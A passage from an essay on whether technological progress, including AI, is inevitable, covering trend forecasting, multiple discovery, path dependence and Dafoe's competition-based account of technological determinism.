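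In *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’*, Voros defines the ninth threshold as the time when fossil fuels no longer supply most of the energy human societies use, a definition that doesn't involve AI. Following the futurist James Dator, he sorts possible futures into continued growth, collapse, a society disciplined by shared values, and a transformed society. He considers a slow collapse or "descent" over decades to centuries most likely, unless a catastrophe or an energy breakthrough intervenes.

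Voros is right that fossil fuels are finite, and that two centuries of growth can't simply be extended if the fuel behind them is running down. His claim that whatever replaces fossil fuels will support less complexity is doubtful. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since he wrote, and he treated a breakthrough of that kind as an unlikely exception. His forecast therefore depends much more on the future of energy technology than on Big History, which people who expect the opposite also accept.

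### Popper on trends and knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that a trend is not a law. A law of nature describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, so scientists can test it repeatedly, whereas a trend describes what happened in one place over one period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper remarked that a trend such as population growth might continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster's curve broke down in this way. The history of life and technology on Earth is also a single case, so nobody can check whether other planets follow the same curve.

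People often forecast from trends successfully, and Popper accepted this for trends whose conditions we know and can watch. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, held for decades, and LePoire notes that chip makers helped make it come true by planning around it. Kurzweil's idea that better tools speed up invention may explain some of the longer acceleration, but it leaves out the conditions that could stop that acceleration. LePoire imagines an Earth on which coal and oil never formed. Steam engines and electricity would probably still have arrived, since early engines burned wood and dams could drive generators, but computers might have come much later. If so, the recent end of the milestone curve depends on coal and oil having formed hundreds of millions of years ago.

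Popper's other argument is that nobody can predict the part of history that depends on future discoveries. New knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who knew it would already have discovered it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it may not rule out predicting its effects or rough date. An engineer in 1990 could have estimated how many transistors a chip would hold in 2000 without knowing how anyone would make it. Likewise, a forecaster might correctly predict that AI will pass a certain test by a certain year without knowing how the system will work inside.

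In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman warns that past events look inevitable to people who know how they turned out, which tempts them to expect the same course to continue. American social scientists did this in the 1950s and 1960s when they assumed that poorer countries would all follow the West's path to the same outcome. Gilman recommends working out several plausible futures instead of projecting one.

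### What a real trend would leave open

Even if the long acceleration is real and will continue, we can infer very little about AI from it. Energy is the best basis for a forecast, because Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, is at least a physical quantity. But LePoire points out that a greater flow of energy is necessary but not sufficient for greater complexity, and that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. If society as a whole uses more energy, the trend could continue whether AI needs its own power station or runs on a phone.

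The predicted dates vary too widely to be useful for timing. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* lists estimates for the singularity of 2005 to 2030, based on trends in machine intelligence, and 2026, based on population. Kurzweil's estimate is 2045. Modis gives 2052, but for an ordinary milestone that might have nothing to do with AI.

The curves can't be used to predict the goals or design of AI systems. On Modis's list, the transistor and nuclear energy are a single milestone, and the list doesn't record what an invention is for or who controls it. An AI system that reliably follows instructions would therefore appear at the same point on the chart as one that deceives its users.

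Short-run measures of AI progress are much narrower, and forecasts based on them can be proved wrong quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 its estimates for the best models had passed ten hours, with wide margins of error because the tests included few tasks that long. If the doubling stopped, METR would probably notice within a year or so, whereas Modis may have to wait until the 2050s to learn whether he was right. METR's trend also depends on conditions that people can monitor, such as spending on chips. However, it is still a trend in Popper's sense, and it covers only tasks that someone can score.

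Advances are hard to forecast even with good annual data. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.7 million electronic components, such as memory chips. In the 29 capabilities they examined most closely, 78 percent of the bursts of major improvement lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities, adding information about products and competing manufacturers to the record of past advances didn't improve the forecasts. If AI improves in similar jumps, a forecaster could be right about the average pace over ten years and still miss the year of the most important advance.

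## Would the same technologies appear if history ran again?

A chart of milestones records a single run of history, so it can't show whether another run would have produced the same ones. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some early date, erasing everything after it, and letting the tape play again. He thought that almost any change near the start, even a slight one, would send evolution down a completely different path. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy asks whether people in 2022 would still have had wheels, steam engines and the internet if history had gone differently from soon after our species evolved, or whether their technology would have worked on principles alien to us.

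Gould's main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals left no descendants, and Gould argued that nobody looking at them at the time could have picked out the survivors. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied that evolution often reaches the same solution more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. The two eyes still differ in detail. Nerve fibres run across the front of the vertebrate retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while an octopus's fibres run behind the retina and leave no blind spot.

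Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve came to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and that took about 31,500 generations, although the flasks had always contained citrate. When Lenski's team restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability reappeared mainly in samples from generation 20,000 or later, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it more likely. But a different laboratory later got citrate-eating bacteria within about a hundred generations by giving them little else to eat. The strength of selection can therefore affect how much a trait's appearance depends on earlier chance events.

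Kevin Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, expects that the same inventions would appear in a very similar order if history ran again. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he concedes that only a time machine could prove this, and relies on three kinds of evidence. Some trends, such as Moore's law, hold steady despite attempts to shift them. Ancient peoples on different continents developed technologies in a similar order with little or no contact. And most inventions, he says, had more than one independent inventor. Steady trends are weak evidence, for the reasons Popper gave, so Kelly's case depends mostly on the other two.

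### Inventions with more than one inventor

Multiple discovery means that two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases and argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway.

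They use a loose standard for what counts as the same invention. Their list names five inventors of the steamboat, including Jouffroy, whose boat ran on a French river in 1783, and Fulton, who started a commercial service in New York 24 years later, in 1807.

The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He considered it normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, and thought that discoveries made only once needed explaining. He believed many of those would also have been made more than once if other researchers hadn't dropped their projects after seeing the answer in print. That surely happens, but it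 makes his claim hard to test, because he can explain any discovery with a single finder this way.

The strongest modern statement comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They want this conclusion for an argument about AI, but most of their evidence is older:

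- On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. On the same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of a very similar design. The patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.
- In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Neither knew of the other's work.
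- Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines in the spring of 1937, about a month apart.

Aluminium is the clearest case of independent invention. Dynamos had recently made large currents affordable, and two young chemists who had never met used them in the same way. Independence is less certain for the telephone and the jet engine. Historians still argue over whether Bell learned something from Gray's filing. Whittle's jet engine patent had been public for several years by 1937, and von Ohain's patent attorney came across it while von Ohain was preparing his own.

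We can also learn little from these examples about how long an invention could have waited. Barnett and colleagues claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible, and their own example from AI is consistent with this. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The engineer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), agrees that many famous inventors won close races, but points out that everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before Charles Townes put it together. He thinks long waits like this may be common.

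Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the maser independently in Moscow at about the same time as Townes did in New York. Physicists in both countries had recently learned to work with microwaves from wartime radar work, which probably explains the timing better than the date at which a maser first became possible, about thirty years earlier. Simultaneous invention therefore doesn't show that a technology appeared as soon as it could have.

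### Aztecs and Spaniards

Bell and Gray read the same journals, so their work was not fully independent. Parallels between societies that had no contact avoid this weakness. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that Aztecs and Spaniards both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, dyed cotton clothing and large stone monuments. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army.

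Farming is the most impressive example of parallel invention. People in several parts of the world started farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, after hundreds of thousands of years in which nobody had. A warmer and steadier climate probably made farming practical in all these places. Its repeated invention is good evidence that intelligent hunter-gatherers in such a climate will eventually farm somewhere.

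The rest of the list is less persuasive because Barnett and colleagues went looking for similarities. A list of differences would be just as easy to write. The Aztecs had no iron, no ocean-going ships and no carts, although people in Mexico had put wheels on small clay animals. The list of similarities also includes zero, which Spaniards had learned from India through Arabic mathematicians rather than inventing it independently.

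### What Price's model implies

The historian of science Derek Price showed that chance could produce about as many multiples as Merton had found. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined a tree with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. There is one picker per apple on average, but several hands close on some apples and none on others. If μ is the average number of finders per possible discovery, the share of discoveries with exactly k finders is

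μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

When μ is 1, this gives 37 percent with no finder, 37 percent with exactly one, and 26 percent with more than one. Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, and the model matches their figures well:

| Number of finders | Model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
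| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In this model, people miss more possible discoveries than they make more than once, which weakens the case for treating multiples as proof of inevitability. Historians see only the discoveries that someone made. Of those, 42 percent would be multiples, which looks like strong support for Merton, yet more than a third of possible discoveries would remain unfound. If μ, the average number of times each possible discovery is made, rose from 1 to 1.26, half of all discoveries made would be multiples, but 28 percent of possible discoveries would still go unfound. Reducing that share to 5 percent would require a μ of 3, at which 84 percent of discoveries made would be multiples.

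Real discoveries aren't equally easy to find, and researchers don't choose their problems at random. Suppose that half of the possible discoveries attract two finders each on average and the other half attract none, so the overall average is still one. Multiples rise from 26 to 30 percent of all possible discoveries, but the unfound share also rises, from 37 to 57 percent. Crowding around fashionable problems therefore produces more multiples while leaving more discoveries unmade.

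The model covers one round of picking, and someone may pick an apple in one decade that everyone missed in the decade before. For a replay of history, it is more useful to know how long that takes, which Clancy tries to estimate in *How common is independent discovery?*. He starts from surveys of whole fields instead of lists of famous cases. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists in 1966, and 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where laboratories deposit their results in a shared databank before publication, Hill and Stein found that independent teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 percent of cases. For American patents, disputes over who invented something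 first suggest a rate of only about 0.02 percent.

If a scientist abandons an idea and someone else has a 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. At 2 percent a year, the chance is 67 percent.

Clancy cautions that this calculation assumes the annual chance stays the same and all ideas are alike. In fact, independent discovery seems to be relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. This reconciles the low rates with the famous lists, because Ogburn and Thomas collected important inventions while Hill and Stein counted everything in their field. If history ran again, the telephone would probably still appear, but many of the minor inventions around it might not appear for decades.

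Wars have provided partial reruns of history by cutting groups of scientists off from each other. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers received each other's journals more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent relative to their pre-war share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' topics moved further apart each year of the war. The topics stopped diverging once journals circulated again, but they did not fully converge.

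The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the barriers came down, Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that American mathematics doesn't seem to have changed dramatically after Soviet results arrived, so the two sides had perhaps missed less of what mattered than their separation would suggest.

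### Two refutations on the same day

A very close case of multiple discovery occurred in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting many variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, however clever the method. On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, and Anthropic published one by its own model a few hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both companies date the breakthrough to 16 October. Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the proofs as almost identical and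 quotes Impagliazzo as shocked that it all happened on the same day.

The two proofs were independent in the narrow sense that neither company reports having seen the other's before its own model found one, but in most other ways they were not. Both companies had trained large language models on much the same published mathematics, with similar methods and chips, and both were using them on famous open problems. Both could also have picked this problem because Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field at MIT, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. He told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

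Rumours can also lead two laboratories to work on the same problem at once. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had started after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, they had worked on the problem for almost a year with AI tools from both companies and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

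Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had then adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the pair's work had not influenced OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the related Euler problem in a completely different way. OpenAI told Axios that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Even if Bubeck is right about the method, the choice of problem and the timing were not independent.

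Sometimes the two discoverers use the same model. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* describes two teams that posted solutions to an open problem in quantum encryption three hours apart. They took different approaches, but both used the same OpenAI model. Knowing that a solution exists also helps. After OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open mathematics problems, people gave some of them to older models, which solved them too. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only obstacle had been that nobody had asked. The route to a solution can still vary. Anthropic's Mythos model frequently took a different path when it tackled a geometry problem of Paul Erdős's that OpenAI had just solved, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*.

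Price's model helps show why shared causes matter. If two laboratories always do the same work, every discovery they make is a multiple, but together they find no more than one of them would have found alone. The double refutation is strong evidence that the result was within reach of the best models by October 2026 and would have come soon even if one of the companies had closed in the summer. It is almost no evidence about what would have happened if nobody had built language models, because the two companies share nearly all of their past.

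### Which societies count as evidence?

The best evidence for contingency would be a society that managed well with quite different technology. Matthijs Maas collects premodern cases in *No True Scotland*. Pacific navigators memorised routes using charts made of sticks. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, became a large and powerful hierarchical society without writing. In Neolithic Britain, subsistence farmers built Silbury Hill, which is comparable in age and volume to the Egyptian pyramids.

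A determinist might answer that these were not real technological civilisations. Maas examines several ways to make that distinction and finds that none works well. If a civilisation is a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations converge on those things by definition. Judging societies by what they left behind favours the ones that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers more than 100 metres high, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and nothing remains.

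The most promising criterion for counting a premodern society as evidence is whether its technology led toward the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about what caused that revolution. If cheap coal was decisive, mining is one of the few technologies that matter. If the main cause was a culture of tinkering and improvement, many societies with quite different tools might have industrialized. Maas therefore proposes counting premodern societies as evidence by default, whether their technologies converged or diverged.

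That rule seems fair, and Barnett and colleagues can hardly object to it, since they rely on the Aztecs. If Aztec street grids count as evidence for convergence, Cahokia's lack of writing has to count against it. But Maas chose his examples for being surprising, so they have the same weakness as Barnett and colleagues' list. They show that a large society can do without writing, but not how often societies did so or for how long. Finding that out would require a count that includes the ordinary cases.

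The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, says that we lack a full picture of the alternatives that once existed, so we wrongly assume that the path taken was the only one. The essay also describes an executive who predicted, when Google Glass was new, that within three years it would seem barbaric to go without information displayed on one's glasses. If Google Glass had succeeded, people might now consider it inevitable.

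### Petrov, weather and climate

Some critics of technological determinism argue from rare, decisive events. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, and his superiors might then have decided to start a nuclear war. If a few moments like this have enormous effects, the accidents of history don't average out, and several in a row could make two histories very different.

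The incident is good evidence that survival was contingent, but much weaker evidence about technology. A nuclear war would have destroyed factories, laboratories and most of the people able to run them, and it might have delayed the mobile phone by decades or for good. But it would not have made the survivors choose a different kind of phone. A determinist can accept this by adding the condition that a capable society has to survive. But the determinist can't then say that the future will be the same whatever anyone chooses, because some choices decide whether such a society survives.

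To show that technology itself is contingent, a critic needs an event that left society intact but changed what it built. Movable type is only a partial example, because printing appeared in both China and Europe. Bi Sheng was printing with it in China around 1040, four centuries before Gutenberg, but a Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters and a European one needed only a few dozen letters. Because of this difference in writing systems, which nobody had designed with printing in mind, the technique spread much faster in Europe and had far larger effects there.

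Small accidents and large regularities can coexist in the history of technology, as they do in the weather. Weather is chaotic, so nobody can forecast the temperature in New York on a particular day five years from now, but it is easy to forecast that New York will be cold in December, because the season depends more on the tilt of the Earth than on any single storm. Similarly, the name on the telephone patent may have depended on what time a lawyer filed the application, while long-distance electric communication depended on physics and on how much people wanted it.

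The comparison with climate is limited because our confidence in a forecast for December comes from having seen many Decembers, and we have seen the history of industrial technology only once. Climate can also have more than one stable state. The whole Earth froze over in the distant past, and once ice covered most of the surface, it reflected enough sunlight to keep the planet cold for millions of years. If technology also has several stable states, an early accident could decide which one a society ends up in.

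### How early luck can last

This effect, in which later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, is called path dependence. Its simplest model is Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. You start with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, then repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, because a red first draw leaves two reds among three balls. Two blues and one of each also have a chance of 1/3. Every possible number of reds is equally likely however many draws there are, so after a hundred draws, each total from 0 to 100 has a chance of 1 in 101. The proportion of red eventually settles, because one more ball hardly changes an urn of a thousand, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who saw only that one run ended at 83 percent red might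 invent a reason why that result was inevitable.

Chance matters less if the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour, about two-thirds of runs end with between 39 and 61 percent red. Chance matters more if a colour's share has a stronger effect on the next draw. If the odds of drawing a colour depend on the square of its number of balls, one colour eventually gets every new ball. Brian Arthur used models of this kind to study rival technologies, and the result resembles lock-in, where switching to another technology has become very costly.

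Rival technologies, unlike the red and blue balls, usually differ in quality. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested what happens in that case in their Music Lab experiment. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles, and their downloads served as a measure of quality. The researchers in effect ran the same market eight times by dividing the other visitors among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

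The hits differed from world to world. One song, which ranked 26th in quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. But the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so social influence mostly changed the rankings of the many songs in between. If technologies behave like this, a much better design will usually win, and chance will decide among designs of similar merit. However, songs are easy to try, and switching to another one doesn't require retraining or rebuilding a factory.

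The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of technological lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it won because of an early lead. The layout suited the typewriters of the 1870s, whose type bars tended to jam. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was much faster, but almost nobody switched to it. David cited wartime experiments in which the US Navy recovered the cost of retraining typists within days.

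Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed nearly all of this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were poorly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got the same amount of extra practice. QWERTY had also faced many rival keyboards in its early years, and its typists had won speed contests.

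Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that we lose little by using QWERTY. That undermines the claim that history locked in a much worse design, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. Several other layouts would presumably have worked as well, so the keyboard is a fair example of contingency in a detail.

AI research may contain a more important case. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations at once, but the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did them one after another. Chip makers developed graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once, mainly for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues in Toronto trained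 a network on two gaming cards and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Manufacturers have since built chips designed for neural networks, which makes it more expensive to test ideas that don't fit those chips.

This looks like Pólya's urn, with large investments reinforcing an early lead. The hardware lottery clearly affected timing, because much of the theory existed decades before suitable hardware. It is harder to say whether it affected the eventual outcome. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s, so the idea seems to have been easy to find. Without video games, researchers might have developed the same networks ten or twenty years later, or they might have developed something else that worked. Nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives, so we don't know whether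 one of them would have worked better.

### Clancy's position

Clancy thinks path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. He thinks people can do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms will tend to show up eventually in one form or another. He expects path dependence because the number of possible combinations is immense, inventors have explored them haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. Arthur goes further, saying in a passage quoted in Blind Electric Ray's *Brian Arthur has trouble seeing where innovation* that we would have developed different technologies if we had uncovered natural phenomena in a different order.

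Clancy accepts much of this but gives reasons to expect some convergence. Perhaps only a small fraction of the possible combinations are useful. The regularities of nature are the same everywhere, and people can discover them by many routes. A society that began with chemistry instead of mechanics would still find that a current through a wire deflects a compass needle. Inventors can also compare designs before building them, which evolution can't do.

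The evidence fits this middle position better than either extreme. Aluminium smelting and the two refutations suggest that important results come soon once many people want them and have the tools. The maser and the separated mathematicians suggest that results which would eventually appear can still take decades. Clancy's claim about paradigms is the hardest part to test because it depends on how broadly we define a paradigm. For example, cheap artificial light would probably appear in almost any history with industry, but a glowing filament in a vacuum is less certain because gas mantles and arc lamps also worked.

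Small early choices can have lasting effects, as they did on Japan's electricity grids. In the 1890s a company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second, and one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Both frequencies work well, and nobody has found it worth the cost to unify them, so Japan still has two grids. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east. The west had spare electricity, but the converters between the grids could carry only about one gigawatt, and the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts.

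## Does competition force societies to adopt what works?

Japan can keep two grid frequencies because neither half of the country would gain much by switching to the other's. Britain's early electricity supply was far more divided. In 1913 Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers and ten frequencies. The historian Thomas Hughes thought this arrangement suited a political culture attached to local control. During the First World War, munitions factories needed more power than small stations could cheaply provide. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and a national grid was running by the mid-1930s.

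The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses this case to argue that people can arrange technology to suit their values only until doing so puts them at too great a competitive disadvantage. He developed the argument to resolve a long dispute over technological determinism, in which each side had a good point that the other tended to ignore.

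### From the hand-mill to the force field

Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Taken literally, this is wrong, since many feudal lords owned water mills, and steam engines ran in Soviet factories as well as capitalist ones. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a weaker version in a 1967 article, "Do Machines Make History?". A steam-powered mill needs workers who keep regular hours, supervisors to watch them and mechanics to repair the engine, so a society full of such mills will have different social classes from a society of hand-mills. Heilbroner thought technology had this much influence mainly in periods when societies had freed technical change but not yet built institutions able to direct it.

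He returned to the subject in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), where he tried to explain how a machine could change a society. He compared a market economy to a magnet's force field, which lines up iron filings. People there try to buy cheaply and earn more, so when a machine changes costs, they respond in the same direction without anyone ordering them to. Power looms, for example, made cotton cloth so cheap that the number of hand-loom weavers in Britain's cotton industry fell from about 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s. A medieval lord who owned the district's only mill, and could oblige his tenants to use it, felt no comparable pressure. If Heilbroner was right, much of the force that people attribute to machines comes from markets.

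The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought the pressure extended well beyond markets. He wrote about *la technique*, which he defined, in a passage Shaw Garlock quotes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" with the greatest possible efficiency. It includes advertising and office management as well as machinery. Once people can measure which of two methods works better, Ellul argued, they no longer really choose between them, any more than they choose whether four is greater than three. But this holds only if they agree on what the method is for. Buyers who agree on which of two lamps gives more light per watt may still disagree about which is better if they also care about price and colour.

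Langdon Winner, a political theorist, took up the idea in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. He argued that large technical systems need fuel, trained staff and steady demand, and that people gradually adjust their goals to supply them. He blamed this partly on inattention and didn't think machines had wills. He also criticized talk of inevitability, warning in his 1998 MIT Technology Review column *Prophets of Inevitability* that if everyone believes a trend is inescapable, it probably will be. This danger is real when a trend depends on what people expect, as when a town council doesn't debate surveillance cameras because it assumes they are inevitable. The warning is much less relevant when a rival will go ahead whatever the council believes.

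### How the bicycle got its tyres

Winner's own example of a technological choice was the refrigerator. American households could once buy refrigerators that ran on gas, and he attributed the success of electric ones to the power industry's influence over consumers. This is plausible, and the two kinds did much the same job, so choosing the worse one did not cause any country to lose a war or a market.

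The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case for choice in 1984 with a history of the bicycle. The usual bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, because a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. A rider who hit a stone could fly over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and the risk, but many women and older men considered the machine unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argued that designers had no single problem to solve, because these groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for. The industry settled on the low bicycle with two equal wheels and a chain only after about two decades of rival designs. Their approach became known as the social construction of technology, and its supporters are called constructivists.

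The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in the late 1880s as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't consider a problem. Spectators laughed at the fat tyres when they first appeared on a racetrack, until the riders using them won. Cyclists then accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker are right that the tyre's meaning changed and that its success was not obvious beforehand. But racing settled the argument, because anyone who kept solid tyres lost. Even their best-known example therefore includes the kind of competition that determinists emphasise.

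Hughes took a position between the constructivists and the determinists. Like Collingridge, he thought that a technology becomes harder to change as it grows, an effect he called technological momentum. A large technical system eventually shapes people more than they shape it, so constructivists may be right about young systems and determinists about old ones. Momentum explains why a large system is hard to change, but not why it grew large.

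### Dafoe's account

By the 1990s the constructivists had largely won among specialists. Chandler (1995) observed that sociologists often used "determinist" as a term of abuse. Dafoe began his doctorate in a department where people held this view, and concluded that they had dismissed several reasonable ideas along with the bad ones. His 2015 paper on technological determinism separates them, and he went through them again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation:

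- **Technological politics.** People build their political aims into things. Planners gave Paris long, straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- **Technological momentum.** This is Hughes's idea. American cities that spread out for cars are now hard to rebuild for walkers.
- **Unintended consequences.** Societies keep adopting technologies whose effects nobody foresaw, and so drift in directions that nobody chose.
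- **Long-run trends.** Over centuries, the fastest transport has become faster, the best materials more durable and the tallest buildings taller, across many changes of ruler and belief.

These ideas differ greatly in how much choice they allow. Technological politics involves a great deal of choice, but only for the planners. Unintended consequences imply a lack of control but give no reason to expect any particular direction. Only the long-run trends come close to the idea that technology follows its own course.

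Dafoe noticed that scholars who studied individual workshops and meetings usually found choice, while those who studied centuries usually found pressure. He thinks both can be right, because some forces are visible only at a large scale. A scientist watching a pond will explain its waves by wind and thrown stones and see no sign of the Moon, even though the Moon moves the ocean's tides. Similarly, war is absent from most places in most years, but very few societies avoid it over several centuries.

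Dafoe proposes a mechanism for long-run pressure called military-economic adaptationism. A society can live as it likes as long as it has enough resources and can defend them. When one society gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals must adopt the technology too or lose resources to that society. Dafoe answers an old slogan against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

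Competition usually selects a whole sociotechnical system: a technology together with the organisation and habits that make it work. Selection also happens at several levels. Individual tastes and local culture have considerable influence, but economic competition limits which cultures can support themselves, and military competition limits which economies survive. Dafoe places the natural environment above these levels, because a society can win all its wars and still ruin its soil. On this account, constructivists have mostly described the lower levels.

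The core of the idea is older. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, offered Marxists a similar mechanism, in which rivalry between societies favours the more technologically advanced. He wisely made the claim probabilistic, since advanced societies have sometimes lost to simpler ones.

Most governments change before a defeat forces them to. Aircraft engineers test wings in wind tunnels so they don't have to learn from crashes, and general staffs study other countries' wars for a similar reason. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. The idea explains how competition can matter in peacetime, but it makes his theory harder to test. A general who wants a new weapon because he fears a rival behaves much like one who wants it for prestige, and Dafoe concedes that historians can read the same evidence either way.

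### Two states and a weapon neither wants

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, can each equip their armies with a new weapon at a cost of 2. If only one has it, that state takes land worth 5 from the other. If both have it, no land changes hands.

| | B declines | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +3 |
| **A adopts** | A +3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

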